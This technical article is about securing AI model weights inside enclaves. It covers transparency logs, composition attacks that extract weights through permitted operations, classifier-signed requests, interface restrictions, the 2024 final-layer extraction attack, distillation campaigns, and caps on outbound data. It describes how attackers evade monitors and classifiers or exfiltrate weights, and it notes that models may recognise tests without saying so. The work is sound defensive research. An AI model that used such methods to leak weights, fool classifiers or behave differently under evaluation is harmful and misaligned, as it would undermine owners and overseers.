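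A transparency log makes it harder to use a secret version of a program. The log is a public list of released versions. Its operator can add entries, but nobody should be able to remove them. The software that decides whether to accept a program requires a valid signature and proof that the program is in the log, so any version it accepts is visible to anyone watching the log. *Confidential Federated Computations* (2024) describes a system that uses Rekor, a log run by an independent non-profit. Outsiders can use Rekor to find every version of the system's ledger software that a user's device could ever accept.

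The proof can be short even when the log is long. Suppose a log contains four releases with hashes a, b, c and d. The operator combines them in pairs and signs the final value:

p = H(a, b)

q = H(c, d)

root = H(p, q)

To prove that c is in the log, the operator supplies d, p and the signed root. The verifier computes q from c and d, combines it with p, and checks that the result matches the root. For a log with a million entries, each proof needs only about 20 hashes. *Confidential Consortium Framework* (2023) uses receipts of this form, which a verifier can check without contacting the log.

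A log exposes a bad release but doesn't prevent one. If a malicious program can run as soon as its entry appears, it may copy the weights before anyone reads the entry. A waiting period would give people time to object, but it would also delay urgent security fixes. Reviewers also need to understand what the entries refer to. Outsiders can see that an unexpected version of a private loader exists, but they can't tell from its hash what it does.

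The log's operator could also cheat, for instance by showing different lists to different people. Some services run the log inside enclaves to prevent this. *Pirateship* (2026) points out that these existing services use protocols designed to survive crashes, so an attacker who breaks into a single enclave may be able to undermine the whole log.

For a key service that accepts only a short list of measurements, a log mainly records changes to that list. It would add more protection to a design like Anthropic's, in which the loader accepts any program with the right signature. If the loader also required proof that the program had been logged, a stolen signing key would no longer be enough to run a program in secret.

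### When permitted operations add up to a leak

Reviewers can approve every program correctly and still leave a way to extract the weights. Suppose one approved program multiplies a matrix of weights by a list of numbers, as every language model must, and another returns a result to the caller. Let the matrix W have the rows (2, 5) and (7, 1). An attacker who can choose the input sends two requests:

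W × (1, 0) = (2, 7)

W × (0, 1) = (5, 1)

Each answer is a column of the matrix, so the attacker now has all the weights in that column. Copying a whole matrix with 8,192 columns would take 8,192 such inputs, which could go into one large batch. Neither program has a bug. In normal use, the result of the multiplication would go to the model's next layer, and only the final answer would leave the enclave.

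The draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, published in March 2026, calls this a composition attack and notes that current commercial accelerators have no mechanism to prevent it. The risk depends on which software chooses the operations. In NVIDIA's confidential mode, that software runs inside the confidential virtual machine, and attestation covers it. In Anthropic's design, the requests come from untrusted software. An attacker there would have little to combine if each signed program ran the whole model, but much more if each program performed a single step. Anthropic's outline does not specify how large these programs would be.

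One proposed remedy is for the accelerator to check the whole sequence of tasks. The Ascend-CC prototype does this with the checksums described earlier, so a host can't add a step that returns an intermediate result. Dhar and colleagues also block a simpler trick, in which the host gives the model's own memory address as the output location. Their accelerator does not copy anything out of memory that holds unencrypted data.

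Checking sequences requires changes to the accelerator's firmware, so the owner needs the chip maker's cooperation. The owner also has to approve every sequence the service might legitimately use. That list could be long, because a busy service handles prompts of different lengths and groups requests in different ways.

The other remedy is to allow only verified fused kernels. A kernel is a program that runs on the accelerator, and a fused kernel combines several operations so that the intermediate results never reach the caller. Reviewers have to verify that no approved kernel can export weights, alone or combined with others. An owner can do this without the chip maker, but the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* warns that it may make the software more complex. Fusing operations also reduces the slowdown from confidential mode because there are fewer kernel launches.

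Fusing kernels produces larger ones that are harder to verify, and it doesn't remove every interaction between kernels. A language model stores intermediate values from earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them for each new token, so reviewers have to check what every other approved kernel could do with those values.

The draft standard leaves open whether either remedy is practical for training, inference, fine-tuning and interpretability research, which studies how a model works internally. Inference is probably the easiest case, since a service runs the same model repeatedly. Interpretability research looks much harder, because researchers need to see the intermediate values that fused kernels are supposed to hide.

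### When the code is secret too

Sometimes the owner of the weights can't read the code that will handle them. A company might sell fast serving software but refuse to share its source. The owner would then know the program's measurement but couldn't tell what it does.

*Attestable Audit* (Imamura, 2026) proposes a way to attest properties of such a program without revealing its source code. The method uses two enclaves whose own software is open to inspection.

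1. A builder enclave compiles the secret source. It signs a report containing the hash of the source, the hash of the build settings and the measurement of the finished program.
2. An auditor enclave runs a set of checks on the same source. It signs a report containing the same two hashes, the configuration of the checks and their results.
3. The owner confirms that the hashes in the two reports match, and that the measurement in the builder's report is the same as that of the running program.

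The owner then knows that the running program was built from source code that produced those results. How useful this is depends on the checks. A formal proof might establish that no path through the program copies weights to the output, if its assumptions hold. Fuzzing, which feeds a program many unusual inputs, can show only that no failure appeared during the test.

The developer can also run many audits and show the owner only the favourable ones. Imamura therefore recommends that whoever relies on the reports specify the required checks in advance. A neutral party should also run the two enclaves, because a developer with physical access to the machine might be able to forge the reports.

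The prototype is much simpler than the proposal. It checks the syntax of a Python script inside an SGX enclave, scans it with the security tool Bandit, and signs the results. It leaves out the builder and the final comparison. Showing that a large serving program can't leak weights would be far harder than finding common mistakes in a script.

Imamura also sketches a version for secret weights. An auditor enclave with a confidential GPU would test a model, for example on its resistance to malicious instructions hidden in its input, and sign the score with the hash of the weights. An open-source server would later hash the weights it loads and include that hash in its attestation. Users could then confirm that they were getting the model that earned the score, but the weights would be no harder to steal.

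### Software that changes every week

An AI company may change its serving software every week to support new models or run them faster. That software also depends on an operating system, drivers and frameworks that are too large for anyone to review in full. If all of it needs careful review before it can access the weights, engineers will have to slow down or the reviews will become superficial.

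Dividing the software into trusted and untrusted parts avoids much of this conflict. Anthropic reserves strict review for the loader and the programs it runs. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* applies a similar approach to whole data centres. Only tested and signed software may run on machines with access to the weights, and engineers may not write code interactively there. Elsewhere on the protected network, experimental code, including code written by AI models, can run in confined environments without full human review.

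The division works well for software that schedules requests or manages accounts, which doesn't need the weights. It helps less with kernels, because they work directly on the decrypted weights. Engineers often rewrite kernels to make a model faster, and a new architecture may need new ones. The loader could stay the same for a year while the signed programs it runs changed every week, and each one would need the same careful review. On NVIDIA hardware, the trusted part also includes a guest operating system and NVIDIA's closed-source CUDA software, which the owner can't fully inspect.

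AI models may make it possible to review much more code. Clinton predicts that within two to five years, software will stop shipping with security bugs because every build system will run a model comparable to Anthropic's Mythos. The forecast comes from a company that sells such models, but better automated review would clearly help with code that people don't have time to read. However, the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* warns that attackers may write code specifically to mislead AI reviewers. An owner that relies on AI review would therefore still need people to approve the programs that handle decrypted weights.

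## Which requests the service accepts

Even a carefully reviewed loader has to send something out. In the design by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the enclave communicates with the outside only through one predefined tunnel to the host. A user, or a thief who can't break the enclave, can get from the model only what passes through that tunnel. The owner therefore has to decide which requests the loader will run and what it may return.

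A policy-checked interface is a fixed list of operations, each with conditions on who may call it, how often, with what input, and what may come back. The service refuses anything that is not on the list. A short policy might look like this:

| Operation | Who may call it | How often | Input | What comes back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generate text | Any paying account | 1,000 times a minute | Prompts that pass a misuse check | Up to 8,000 tokens of text |
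| Report token probabilities | One named evaluator | 100 times in total | Any prompt | The five likeliest tokens at each step |
| Load a model | Two of the owner's engineers together | Once a week | Encrypted, signed weights | "Loaded" or "failed" |

Some AI services already restrict who may send them requests. OpenAI's *Changelog* for August 2026 lists two access tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red, that the company opened only to approved cybersecurity defenders.

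### How much of the model each operation exposes

A model with a vocabulary of 131,072 tokens and 80 layers, each passing on 8,192 numbers per token, would have roughly 70 billion weights. At two bytes per number, the operations compare as follows for this model.

| Operation | What the caller receives | Amount | Who can get it in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text generation | The tokens the model chose | 17 bits per token | Any customer |
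| Token probabilities | The likelihood of each possible next token | 262 kB per token for the full list | Customers of some models, usually for the likeliest few tokens |
| Embeddings | A list of numbers that represents a text | 16 kB per text | Any customer, usually from a separate model |
| Fine-tuning | Text from a version trained on the caller's data | 17 bits per token | Business customers of some providers |
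| Internal activations | The numbers that layers pass to one another | 1.3 MB per token | A few outside evaluators |
| File export | The weights | 140 GB, once | Nobody, unless the owner publishes the model |

The amount of data a request returns is only a rough guide to its risk. An embedding is small but comes straight from inside the model. Fine-tuning returns only text, but it lets the caller change how the model behaves. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 120 studies of hosted language models, includes attacks that use fine-tuning to remove a model's safety training. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) puts fine-tuning above activations because it ranks types of access by what an evaluator can do with them rather than by how much data leaves.

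Some providers now offer less than the table would allow. Several current models don't return token probabilities, which make it easier to reconstruct parts of a model. *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, quotes the error message "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models". Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK 相容性*, a guide to calling Claude through OpenAI's software, lists the probability field as always empty.

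OpenAI is also ending self-serve fine-tuning. According to its *Deprecations*, it closed the service to new organisations in May 2026 and will accept no new jobs from anyone after 6 January 2027. The company doesn't give theft as a reason. Tessl, a software company, notes that businesses can still fine-tune Gemini through Google's cloud and Claude through Amazon's. *Deprecation notice*, another OpenAI forum thread, confirms that OpenAI is keeping its embedding model text-embedding-3-small.

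### In front of the enclave or inside it

Ordinary hosted services check requests at a gateway, which Zhou and colleagues describe as the layer that authenticates callers, limits their request rate, applies content rules and bills them. An owner can put the same gateway in front of an enclave and update the gateway daily without changing the loader. But the threat model gives the attacker control of the host, and anyone who controls the machines between the gateway and the enclave can send requests straight to the loader. Encrypting requests with the loader's public key doesn't prevent this on its own, because the attacker can use that key too.

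An attacker who bypasses the gateway gets unlimited use of every operation the loader supports, though not the weights themselves. If the loader can return activations for debugging, the attacker can get those too. The safest way to forbid an operation is therefore to leave it out of the loader.

The host can't bypass a check inside the enclave, and some checks need very little code. Li and colleagues gave their enclave two entry points, one for clients and one for the owner of the private adapter. A client can send prompts and receive answers but can't request the adapter's weights, and the owner can deliver the decryption key but can't see prompts. A loader can also cap the length of an answer with a few lines of code.

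Other conditions add much more to the trusted computing base. The enclave needs account records to identify callers, and a daily limit requires a trustworthy clock and a counter that the host can't reset. To detect requests for help with a weapon, the enclave needs a classifier, which is often another AI model with its own serving software. Misuse rules also change often, and if they are part of the loader, the key service has to approve a new measurement after each change.

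### Running only what a classifier has signed

Anthropic has raised a middle course, in which the loader would run the model only on requests that carry a safety classifier's signature. The classifier judges whether a request is harmful, and it can run outside the loader's enclave. Anthropic mentions the idea briefly as a possible future safeguard and gives no protocol. In one version that would fit its published design, a request would travel like this:

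1. The API server decrypts the user's request, checks the account and turns the text into tokens.
2. It sends the tokens to a separate machine that runs the classifier.
3. If the classifier accepts the request, that machine signs a hash of it.
4. The API server encrypts the request and the signature for the loader, and the untrusted inference server passes them on.
5. The loader decrypts both, recomputes the hash and checks the signature. It also confirms that it has not seen the request's serial number before.
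6. The loader runs the model and encrypts the answer, which returns through the API server.

The signature in step 3 would be

s = Sign(classifier's key, H(tokens, operation, model, output limit, serial number))

Suppose a user asks how to make a pathogen more contagious. The classifier rejects the request, so the machine signs nothing, the API server returns a refusal, and the model doesn't run. An attacker who controls the inference server could forward the request anyway, but the loader would find no signature and stop. If the attacker attached the signature from a harmless request, the hash wouldn't match. Even an attacker who controlled the API server would have to get each request past the classifier.

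The loader needs only the classifier's public key, the code to check signatures, and a record of serial numbers, so the owner can retrain the classifier every week without changing the loader's measurement. However, the classifier's signing key becomes a new target. Someone who stole it could approve any prompt and misuse the model, but would not directly obtain the weights, because the loader would still return only answers.

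A signature on the request doesn't cover the answer, and an innocent-looking prompt can produce a harmful answer. The loader could hold back each part of the answer until a classifier had signed it too, which would add some delay. The method also depends on the classifier's accuracy, since a prompt worded to fool the classifier gets a genuine signature.

### Rules that outsiders can verify

A user or regulator may want proof of which rules the service applies. The simplest way to provide it is to put the policy file in the software image that the hardware measures. Changing a rule then changes the measurement, so whoever controls the key service's list of approved measurements also controls the rules. This method works well for rules that rarely change, such as the list of operations.

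For rules that change every week, the measured program can instead accept any policy file signed with a particular key and include the file's hash in its attestation report. The key's holder can then change the rules without a new approval. Outsiders can see that the rules have changed, but they need the published text to know how. Like the key service's list of approved versions, the policy file needs protection against a host that restores an old copy. Li and colleagues cite an earlier system, Parma (2023), that ties a confidential container's attestation to a policy on what the container may run.

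The proof is more useful if the people relying on it can read the code that applies the rules. Pattern Labs and Anthropic want the enclave's source code open to everyone whose secrets are at stake. The model's owner and the cloud operator can share the code privately, but users can check it only if it is public. An owner could also require an outside body to co-sign every policy change.

A report about the service doesn't prove that the rules were applied to a particular answer. Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, built a system that does. It answers questions about private documents while hiding details that the documents' owners consider sensitive. One model writes the answer, a second (the monitor) looks for sensitive details, and a third rewrites any answer that the monitor flags. The enclave signs a statement at each stage, including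 these:

model statement = Sign(H(weights), challenge)

answer statement = Sign(H(instructions, input statement, model statement, answer), challenge)

monitor statement = Sign(H(monitor, answer statement, verdict), challenge)

Each statement includes the one before it, so a regulator can trace a verdict back to the exact answer, model and input. If the instructions are secret, their owner must publish a hash of them in advance. The hardware attests once to a signing key inside the enclave, and that key signs the statements, because requesting a hardware attestation for each one would be slow.

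Duddu and He tested three models of 7 to 9 billion weights on an H100. They report negligible leakage of sensitive details and a drop of less than six percentage points on general question-answering tests. The result for indirect leaks, such as paraphrases, calls for some caution because the monitor and the judge that scored those leaks were both Qwen3-8B and may have missed the same things. A signed verdict proves only that the monitor reached it, and the monitor can be wrong. The system protects documents rather than weights, but an owner could use the same chain of statements to show that a misuse check ran on every answer.

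### A budget for sensitive outputs

Signed statements help an auditor discover an improper release afterwards. *Beyond Attestation* (Das, 2026) proposes a way to prevent one. It is an Internet-Draft, a working paper that anyone can submit to the IETF, and it describes an architecture without defining a protocol. Its only author is listed as an independent inventor. The current version dates from September 2026 and expires on 10 March 2027. It is not a standard, and the IETF asks people to cite such drafts only as work in progress.

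The draft separates computing an output from releasing it. In its main example, an evaluator may receive at most 100 answers with detailed token probabilities. When the evaluator requests the hundredth, the model computes it, but the protected system holds it back while a checker confirms the model, the type of output, the recipient and the count so far. The checker then raises the count from 99 to 100, and the system releases the answer. On the next request, the model may still compute the probabilities, but they stay inside the protected system.

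Das considers several ways to cheat. An attacker might restore an old copy of the virtual machine in which the count was only 20, so the real count must be stored where restoring a copy can't change it. If two requests arrive when only one release is left, the system must let only one claim it. A crash between counting and sending is harder to handle. If the system gives the allowance back, the evaluator may receive two answers when only one was counted. If it doesn't, they may use up allowance on an answer they never received.

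A service with many servers can divide the releases among them instead of using one shared counter. For example, each of four servers could get 25 of the 100 releases, although one might then run out while another had some left.

The hardest requirement is applying the same decision to every path out of the hardware, including debugging tools, direct memory transfers and links between GPUs. Das acknowledges that a software gateway can count releases and block repeats but can't close those other paths by itself. An enclave or the accelerator's firmware has a better chance of closing them. The draft also doesn't restrict ordinary text answers, so customers can still collect them to train another model.

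### Testing a model without receiving it

Outside evaluators test models for dangerous capabilities, often before release, and they may need operations that customers don't get. Apollo Research (2026), which evaluates leading models, argues that text answers are becoming less reliable evidence because models can recognise a test, sometimes without mentioning it in their written reasoning. Evaluators could check for this by reading the model's activations, or by altering them to see how its behaviour changes, which is called steering.

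Charnock and colleagues define three levels of access. At AL1, evaluators can only send prompts and read outputs. AL2 adds some internal values, such as token probabilities and activations, and AL3 gives full access, including fine-tuning. Charnock and colleagues also want evaluators to get more information and time at the higher levels. Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes outside access to model internals as "currently highly limited".

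Evaluators can run their tests inside the enclave that holds the weights. In August 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum) announced a Google trial in which the evaluators couldn't see the model's weights and Google couldn't see the test prompts. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) gives the details. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on an H100 in Google's cloud, using unpublished prompts from the benchmark organisation MLCommons. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a second test with its own prompts.

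Both sides upload their files to the enclave, which runs code only after both have approved it. If one side wants to hide part of its code, a tool checks that the hidden part uses only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* describes a 2024 rehearsal by Anthropic and the UK institute. The rehearsal used only public material, including the old model GPT-2.

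The Google trial fell short of the full design. Gemini's software uses proprietary functions that the team couldn't replace within the project, so AVERI accepted some code it couldn't inspect. Google also owned the model, ran the cloud, and signed and verified the attestation, so AVERI still had to trust Google with its prompts. The trial was an easy test of weight protection because the weights stayed in Google's own cloud. Trask and colleagues report that legal agreements and code review held the work back more than computing costs did.

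Evaluators in that trial worked from the model's answers. In *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights*, McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026) describe a deeper test on enclaves from their company, Tinfoil. Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank, tested GLM-5.1, a model with about 744 billion weights, using vllm-lens, a tool that copies out activations as each layer runs. Confidential mode slowed the model by 33.4% with the tool attached, compared with 6.7% in normal service. Most of the difference arises because the tool turns off CUDA graphs, so the CPU has to launch every operation separately.

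The service also needs to limit what evaluators who can read activations take away. They might use a probe, a formula that turns 8,192 activations into one score, for example to detect whether the model has recognised a test. The score takes up two bytes, compared with 16,384 for the activations. But someone who ran 8,192 suitably different probes on the same activations could calculate every activation from the scores, so the policy has to limit the number of scores as well as their size. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, presented at the ICML 2026 conference, proposes a standard interface for such measurements with controls on outgoing data. It describes the enclave technology as ready for production, but someone still has to build and test the interface.

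*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* notes the same gap between the secure testing systems that are possible and those in use. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, recommends that developers and evaluators agree on shared access levels.

### Screening prompts that nobody is meant to read

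Checking prompts for misuse can conflict with promising users privacy. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe decrypting prompts either on the provider's server, which lets the provider both screen and read them, or only inside the enclave, which prevents the provider from doing either. *private ai clouds are the future of inference*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that prompts sealed from the provider would also be out of reach of a subpoena. The post puts the chance that both OpenAI and Anthropic will launch such services by mid-2027 at about 70%.

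Sealed prompts make abuse harder to detect. According to sysdesign-wiki, a collection of notes on system design, providers then have to rely on metadata and on monitoring the host. Metadata such as the account, time and message length can reveal a flood of automated requests, but not whether a question is about chemistry homework or nerve agents.

A classifier in its own enclave could screen prompts without letting anyone read them. The signature scheme could work this way if the user's device encrypted each prompt for the classifier's enclave. In Anthropic's 2025 outline, the API server decrypts requests first, so decryption would have to move into an enclave too. But if the provider's staff couldn't read prompts, they couldn't investigate the classifier's mistakes or study new kinds of misuse.

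The provider could let the classifier pass flagged prompts to human reviewers. If a service handled ten million requests a day and the classifier wrongly flagged 0.1% of them, reviewers would see 10,000 innocent prompts daily. The provider could then honestly promise only that nobody reads a prompt unless the classifier flags it. If the provider could secretly install a classifier that flags everything, it could read every prompt without breaking that promise, so the classifier and the rule for releasing prompts need to be part of the measurement.

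Users depend on the provider to keep their prompts private. Zhou and colleagues found no cryptographic or hardware protection against the provider that customers could adopt on their own. Even when a provider offers an enclave service, closed software can make its promises hard to check, a criticism *OpenPcc* (2026) makes of Google's Private AI Compute. An owner who only wants to protect the weights doesn't need to offer this privacy, because reading prompts doesn't expose the model. It can screen every request and tell users that it does.

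## What the answers give away

Condition 5 requires that the service's answers reveal too little for anyone to rebuild the model. No enclave can enforce this, because answers are the one thing it has to release. Customers may use the answers to learn something about the weights or to train an imitation. An attacker who has taken over the server could also send out the weights themselves, disguised as answers. The owner can restrict what customers see and how much they collect, but slowing theft through a compromised server requires a limit on outgoing data.

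### The 2024 attack on the final layer

In 2024, researchers recovered exact information about the weights of commercial language models for the first time, using only the public interface. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, exploited the way a model chooses its next token. The model's last step multiplies a list of internal numbers, the hidden vector, by a matrix called the final layer. This gives a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the model then converts the scores into probabilities:

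scores = W × hidden vector

The matrix W has one row per token and one column per number in the hidden vector. The length of that vector is the model's hidden width, which is usually much smaller than the vocabulary. Meta's first LLaMA models, for example, have a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and widths of 4,096 to 8,192. A list of 32,000 scores can therefore vary in only a few thousand independent ways, and someone who collects enough lists can count those ways to find the width.

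For example, a toy model might have four tokens, a hidden width of 2, and a matrix W with rows (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) and (2, 1).

| Prompt | Hidden vector (secret) | Scores of the four tokens |
|---|---|---|
| A | (3, 1) | 3, 1, 4, 7 |
| B | (1, 2) | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| C | (4, 3) | 4, 3, 7, 11 |
| D | (5, 0) | 5, 0, 5, 10 |

An outsider who sees only the scores will notice that C is A plus B, and that D is twice A minus B. However many prompts they try, every new list will be a mixture of the first two, so the hidden width must be 2. For a real model, the attacker needs slightly more lists than the hidden width. Rounding errors blur the count, so Carlini and colleagues measured how much the lists vary in each independent direction and looked for the point where the variation drops sharply to almost zero. They checked this method on six open models, and the estimate was within one of the true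 width for five of them. For the sixth, the small version of GPT-2, the estimate was 757 instead of 768, and they found that the model uses only 757 of its dimensions.

The same lists also reveal the final layer, up to a linear transformation. In the toy model, the owner could double the first column of W and halve the first number in every hidden vector, and all the scores would stay the same. An outsider can't tell these versions apart, and so recovers W × G, where G is an unknown square matrix with one row and one column for each number in the hidden vector.

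The final layer is a small part of a large model. The previous section's example model, with a vocabulary of 131,072 tokens and a width of 8,192, has about 70 billion weights. Its final layer has 1.07 billion of them, or 1.5%. The unknown matrix G has another 67 million numbers.

### Costs and interface changes

No commercial interface returned complete lists of scores. OpenAI's interface returned probabilities for the five most likely tokens, and its logit bias setting let callers raise or lower the scores of chosen tokens. Over many requests, callers could combine the two features to recover the whole list. With OpenAI's permission, Carlini and colleagues tried the method on five of its models.

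| OpenAI model | Hidden width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of recovering the final layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were correct and asked the researchers not to publish the last two. The researchers recovered the final layer only for ada and babbage, checked it with OpenAI, and deleted the data. After correcting for the unknown matrix G, they found that the recovered weights were nearly identical to the real ones.

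OpenAI and Google, whose PaLM-2 model was also vulnerable, then changed their interfaces to block the attack or make it more expensive. Carlini and colleagues had suggested several defences. A provider can refuse requests that combine logit bias with probabilities, which makes the attack about ten times as expensive. It can also replace logit bias with a list of forbidden tokens, or add noise to the scores. Another option is to disguise the model's width by adding small random dimensions to the final layer, which the researchers did to make the small GPT-2 look 1,024 wide. Most of these defences also limit what honest customers can do, such as using logit bias to keep answers in a required format.

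Zhou and colleagues conclude from this episode that the interface's design directly determines how well a provider can keep its model secret. The specific attack mostly no longer works, because providers restricted the features it needed.

The attack also fell far short of copying a model. The hidden width gives a rough idea of a model's size, but Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical use for the final layer and no obvious way to reach the layer before it. The method works because the last step is a plain multiplication. Earlier layers include non-linear operations, so their outputs don't combine as simply. Other researchers have extracted whole networks exactly, but only small ones of a much simpler type. The exact-extraction attacks on language models in Zhou and colleagues' survey, which covers work up to June 2026, recover at most the hidden width and the final layer.

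### Distillation

A competitor may not need the exact weights, because it can train its own model on the protected model's answers. This is called distillation, and it works with ordinary text answers. AI companies routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. Distilling another company's model usually breaks that company's terms of use.

Early results suggested this threat was limited. Zhou and colleagues cite a study by Gudibande and colleagues, who found that imitation models mostly picked up the original's style and rarely its knowledge or ability. Reports from 2026 describe more ambitious attempts that use far more data and target particular skills.

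In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of distilling its Claude models. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the companies collected more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of the exchanges, Moonshot for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for over 150,000. The companies mainly wanted Claude's skill at reasoning, writing code and using software tools.

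DeepSeek had Claude write out, step by step, the reasoning that might have led to a finished answer, which makes better training material than the answer alone. It also had Claude grade answers against a set of criteria. A company can use such grades as the reward in reinforcement learning, where a model practises a task and training strengthens whatever earned a high score. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

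OpenAI made similar complaints that month in a letter to a committee of the US House of Representatives. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* quotes the letter, which described Chinese companies combining generated data, large-scale cleaning and further training on preferred answers.

The reported scale grew during the year. ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026), a news summary from September, attributes 151 million exchanges to a single operation by Alibaba. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), a joint warning from the same month, reports that six Chinese companies had taken billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024.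 The three US agencies consider distillation the core of these companies' development strategy and believe it has saved them a lot of time and money.

These accounts come from a government that is competing with China and from companies that want protection from competitors. Anthropic used its report to argue for export controls on chips. It says it identified the Chinese labs with high confidence from internet addresses, account data and, in some cases, information from other firms. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not replied to a request for comment when Fox News published *Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts*. Computer Weekly points out that the American developers also face accusations of training on other people's work without permission.

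There is better evidence of how much the companies collected than of how much their models improved as a result. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told Fox News that the improvement in the Chinese models was "meaningful" and "substantial", but that Anthropic could not quantify it precisely. Measuring it would require comparing a model trained with Claude's answers to the same model trained without them, and only the accused companies could easily do that.

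### An imitation is not the weights

Even the largest of these campaigns collected too little data to contain a large model's weights. If each of the 151 million exchanges returned 1,000 tokens, at 17 bits per token as in the previous section's example, the answers would total about 320 gigabytes. A model with a trillion weights takes up 500 gigabytes even at four bits per weight. The answers are also text about code and data analysis, which carries very little information about any particular weight.

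Someone who distils a model gets a different model, with its own weights and perhaps its own architecture, that behaves like the original on the kinds of task they asked about. They need a reasonably good starting model, chips to train it on, and a steady supply of answers. A thief with the weights has the original model immediately, including abilities nobody has thought to ask about, and the owner can't take it back. An owner who discovers distillation can at least close the accounts used for it and keep future models out of reach.

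The difference matters less for some purposes. A company that wants to sell a good coding assistant may get most of what it needs through distillation, so an owner can lose much of its commercial lead even if the enclave keeps its weights perfectly secure. Anthropic also argues that distilled models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards, so dangerous abilities could spread through distillation too.

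The countermeasures have little to do with enclaves. Anthropic lists these:

- classifiers that look for signs of distillation in requests, including attempts to draw out Claude's reasoning
- tools that detect coordinated activity across many accounts
- stricter checks on educational, security-research and start-up accounts, which people often used to set up fraudulent access
- sharing technical evidence with other AI companies, cloud providers and authorities
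- changes to the model and its interface, still in development, that would make answers less useful for training without making them worse for customers

A limit on each account would do little by itself. Sixteen million exchanges across 24,000 accounts average about 670 per account over weeks or months, which is modest for a paying customer. A single request can also look ordinary. The campaign becomes visible only when someone compares requests across accounts and finds thousands of variations on the same few tasks. A service that hides prompts from the provider would have to make this comparison inside an enclave or go without it.

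Owners can also return less in each response. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* counts a model's outputs among the assets to protect, because others could use them for distillation or reverse engineering. It suggests removing the model's written reasoning from responses before they leave the protected machines, mainly to save bandwidth. This would also withhold the most useful training material, but it is only a partial defence, since Anthropic reports that Moonshot tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning. Klein told Fox News that there is no immediate "silver bullet".

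### When the server sends out the weights

A server under an attacker's control can leak much more than one running as intended. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) considers an attacker who has broken into a server and can read the decrypted weights, but can't physically copy them to a portable drive. The attacker has to send them out over the network in traffic that looks like normal answers. To get this far in an enclave service, the attacker must have defeated the isolation or found a flaw in the loader. A limit on outgoing data is then a second line of defence.

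The defence relies on the size of the weights:

time to steal the weights = size of the weights / usable outbound rate

The usable rate is the part of the outgoing traffic that can carry stolen data. If a service runs a 1-terabyte model and sends out 1 terabyte a day, an attacker who could use all of that traffic would copy the weights in a day. If only 0.5% of the traffic can carry hidden data, the attacker can move 5 gigabytes a day and needs 200 days to copy them.

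Extra time helps the owner in two ways. The stolen model may be out of date before the last part arrives, and the owner has longer to notice the theft. Brown and colleagues model the second effect by assuming a fixed chance p of discovery each day:

chance of success = (1 − p)^days

If a theft has a 1% chance of being discovered each day, one that takes 200 days succeeds about 13% of the time, and one that takes 12.5 days succeeds about 88% of the time. Real detection is unlikely to work at such a steady rate, but the example shows why defenders care how long a theft takes.

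Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, divide thefts by speed. A very fast theft may finish before anyone can respond. One that takes days or weeks leaves security staff time to step in, and one that takes months or years may deliver a model that is no longer worth having. They warn that an attacker who controls many servers can steal the weights quickly by taking a small part from each. An owner therefore has to limit the total data sent out by the whole service, since ten thousand servers capped at 1 gigabyte a day each could still send out 10 terabytes a day.

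### A cap that software cannot lift

An attacker who controls the server can probably change any limit set in its software. The *SL5 Standard* therefore calls for hardware that physically limits how fast data can leave a "Weight Enclave", its term for an isolated network of machines with access to the weights. Such a network is much larger than an enclave in the sense of closed memory on a chip. The hardware cap is meant to hold even if every other defence fails and nobody notices the attack. The drafters also want monitoring of traffic and regular accounting of how much data leaves, but they treat the physical cap as the final limit on what an attacker can take.

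To choose a cap, an owner can divide the size of the weights by the time a theft should take. Suppose the model has a trillion weights, and the owner wants a theft to take at least a year. A copy compressed to four bits per weight fills 500 gigabytes, so the cap would be 1.37 gigabytes a day. At about four bytes of text per token, this allows about 340 million tokens a day, or 340,000 answers of 1,000 tokens each. That could be enough for a company's own researchers, who are the main users in the standard's design, but a popular public service would need far more.

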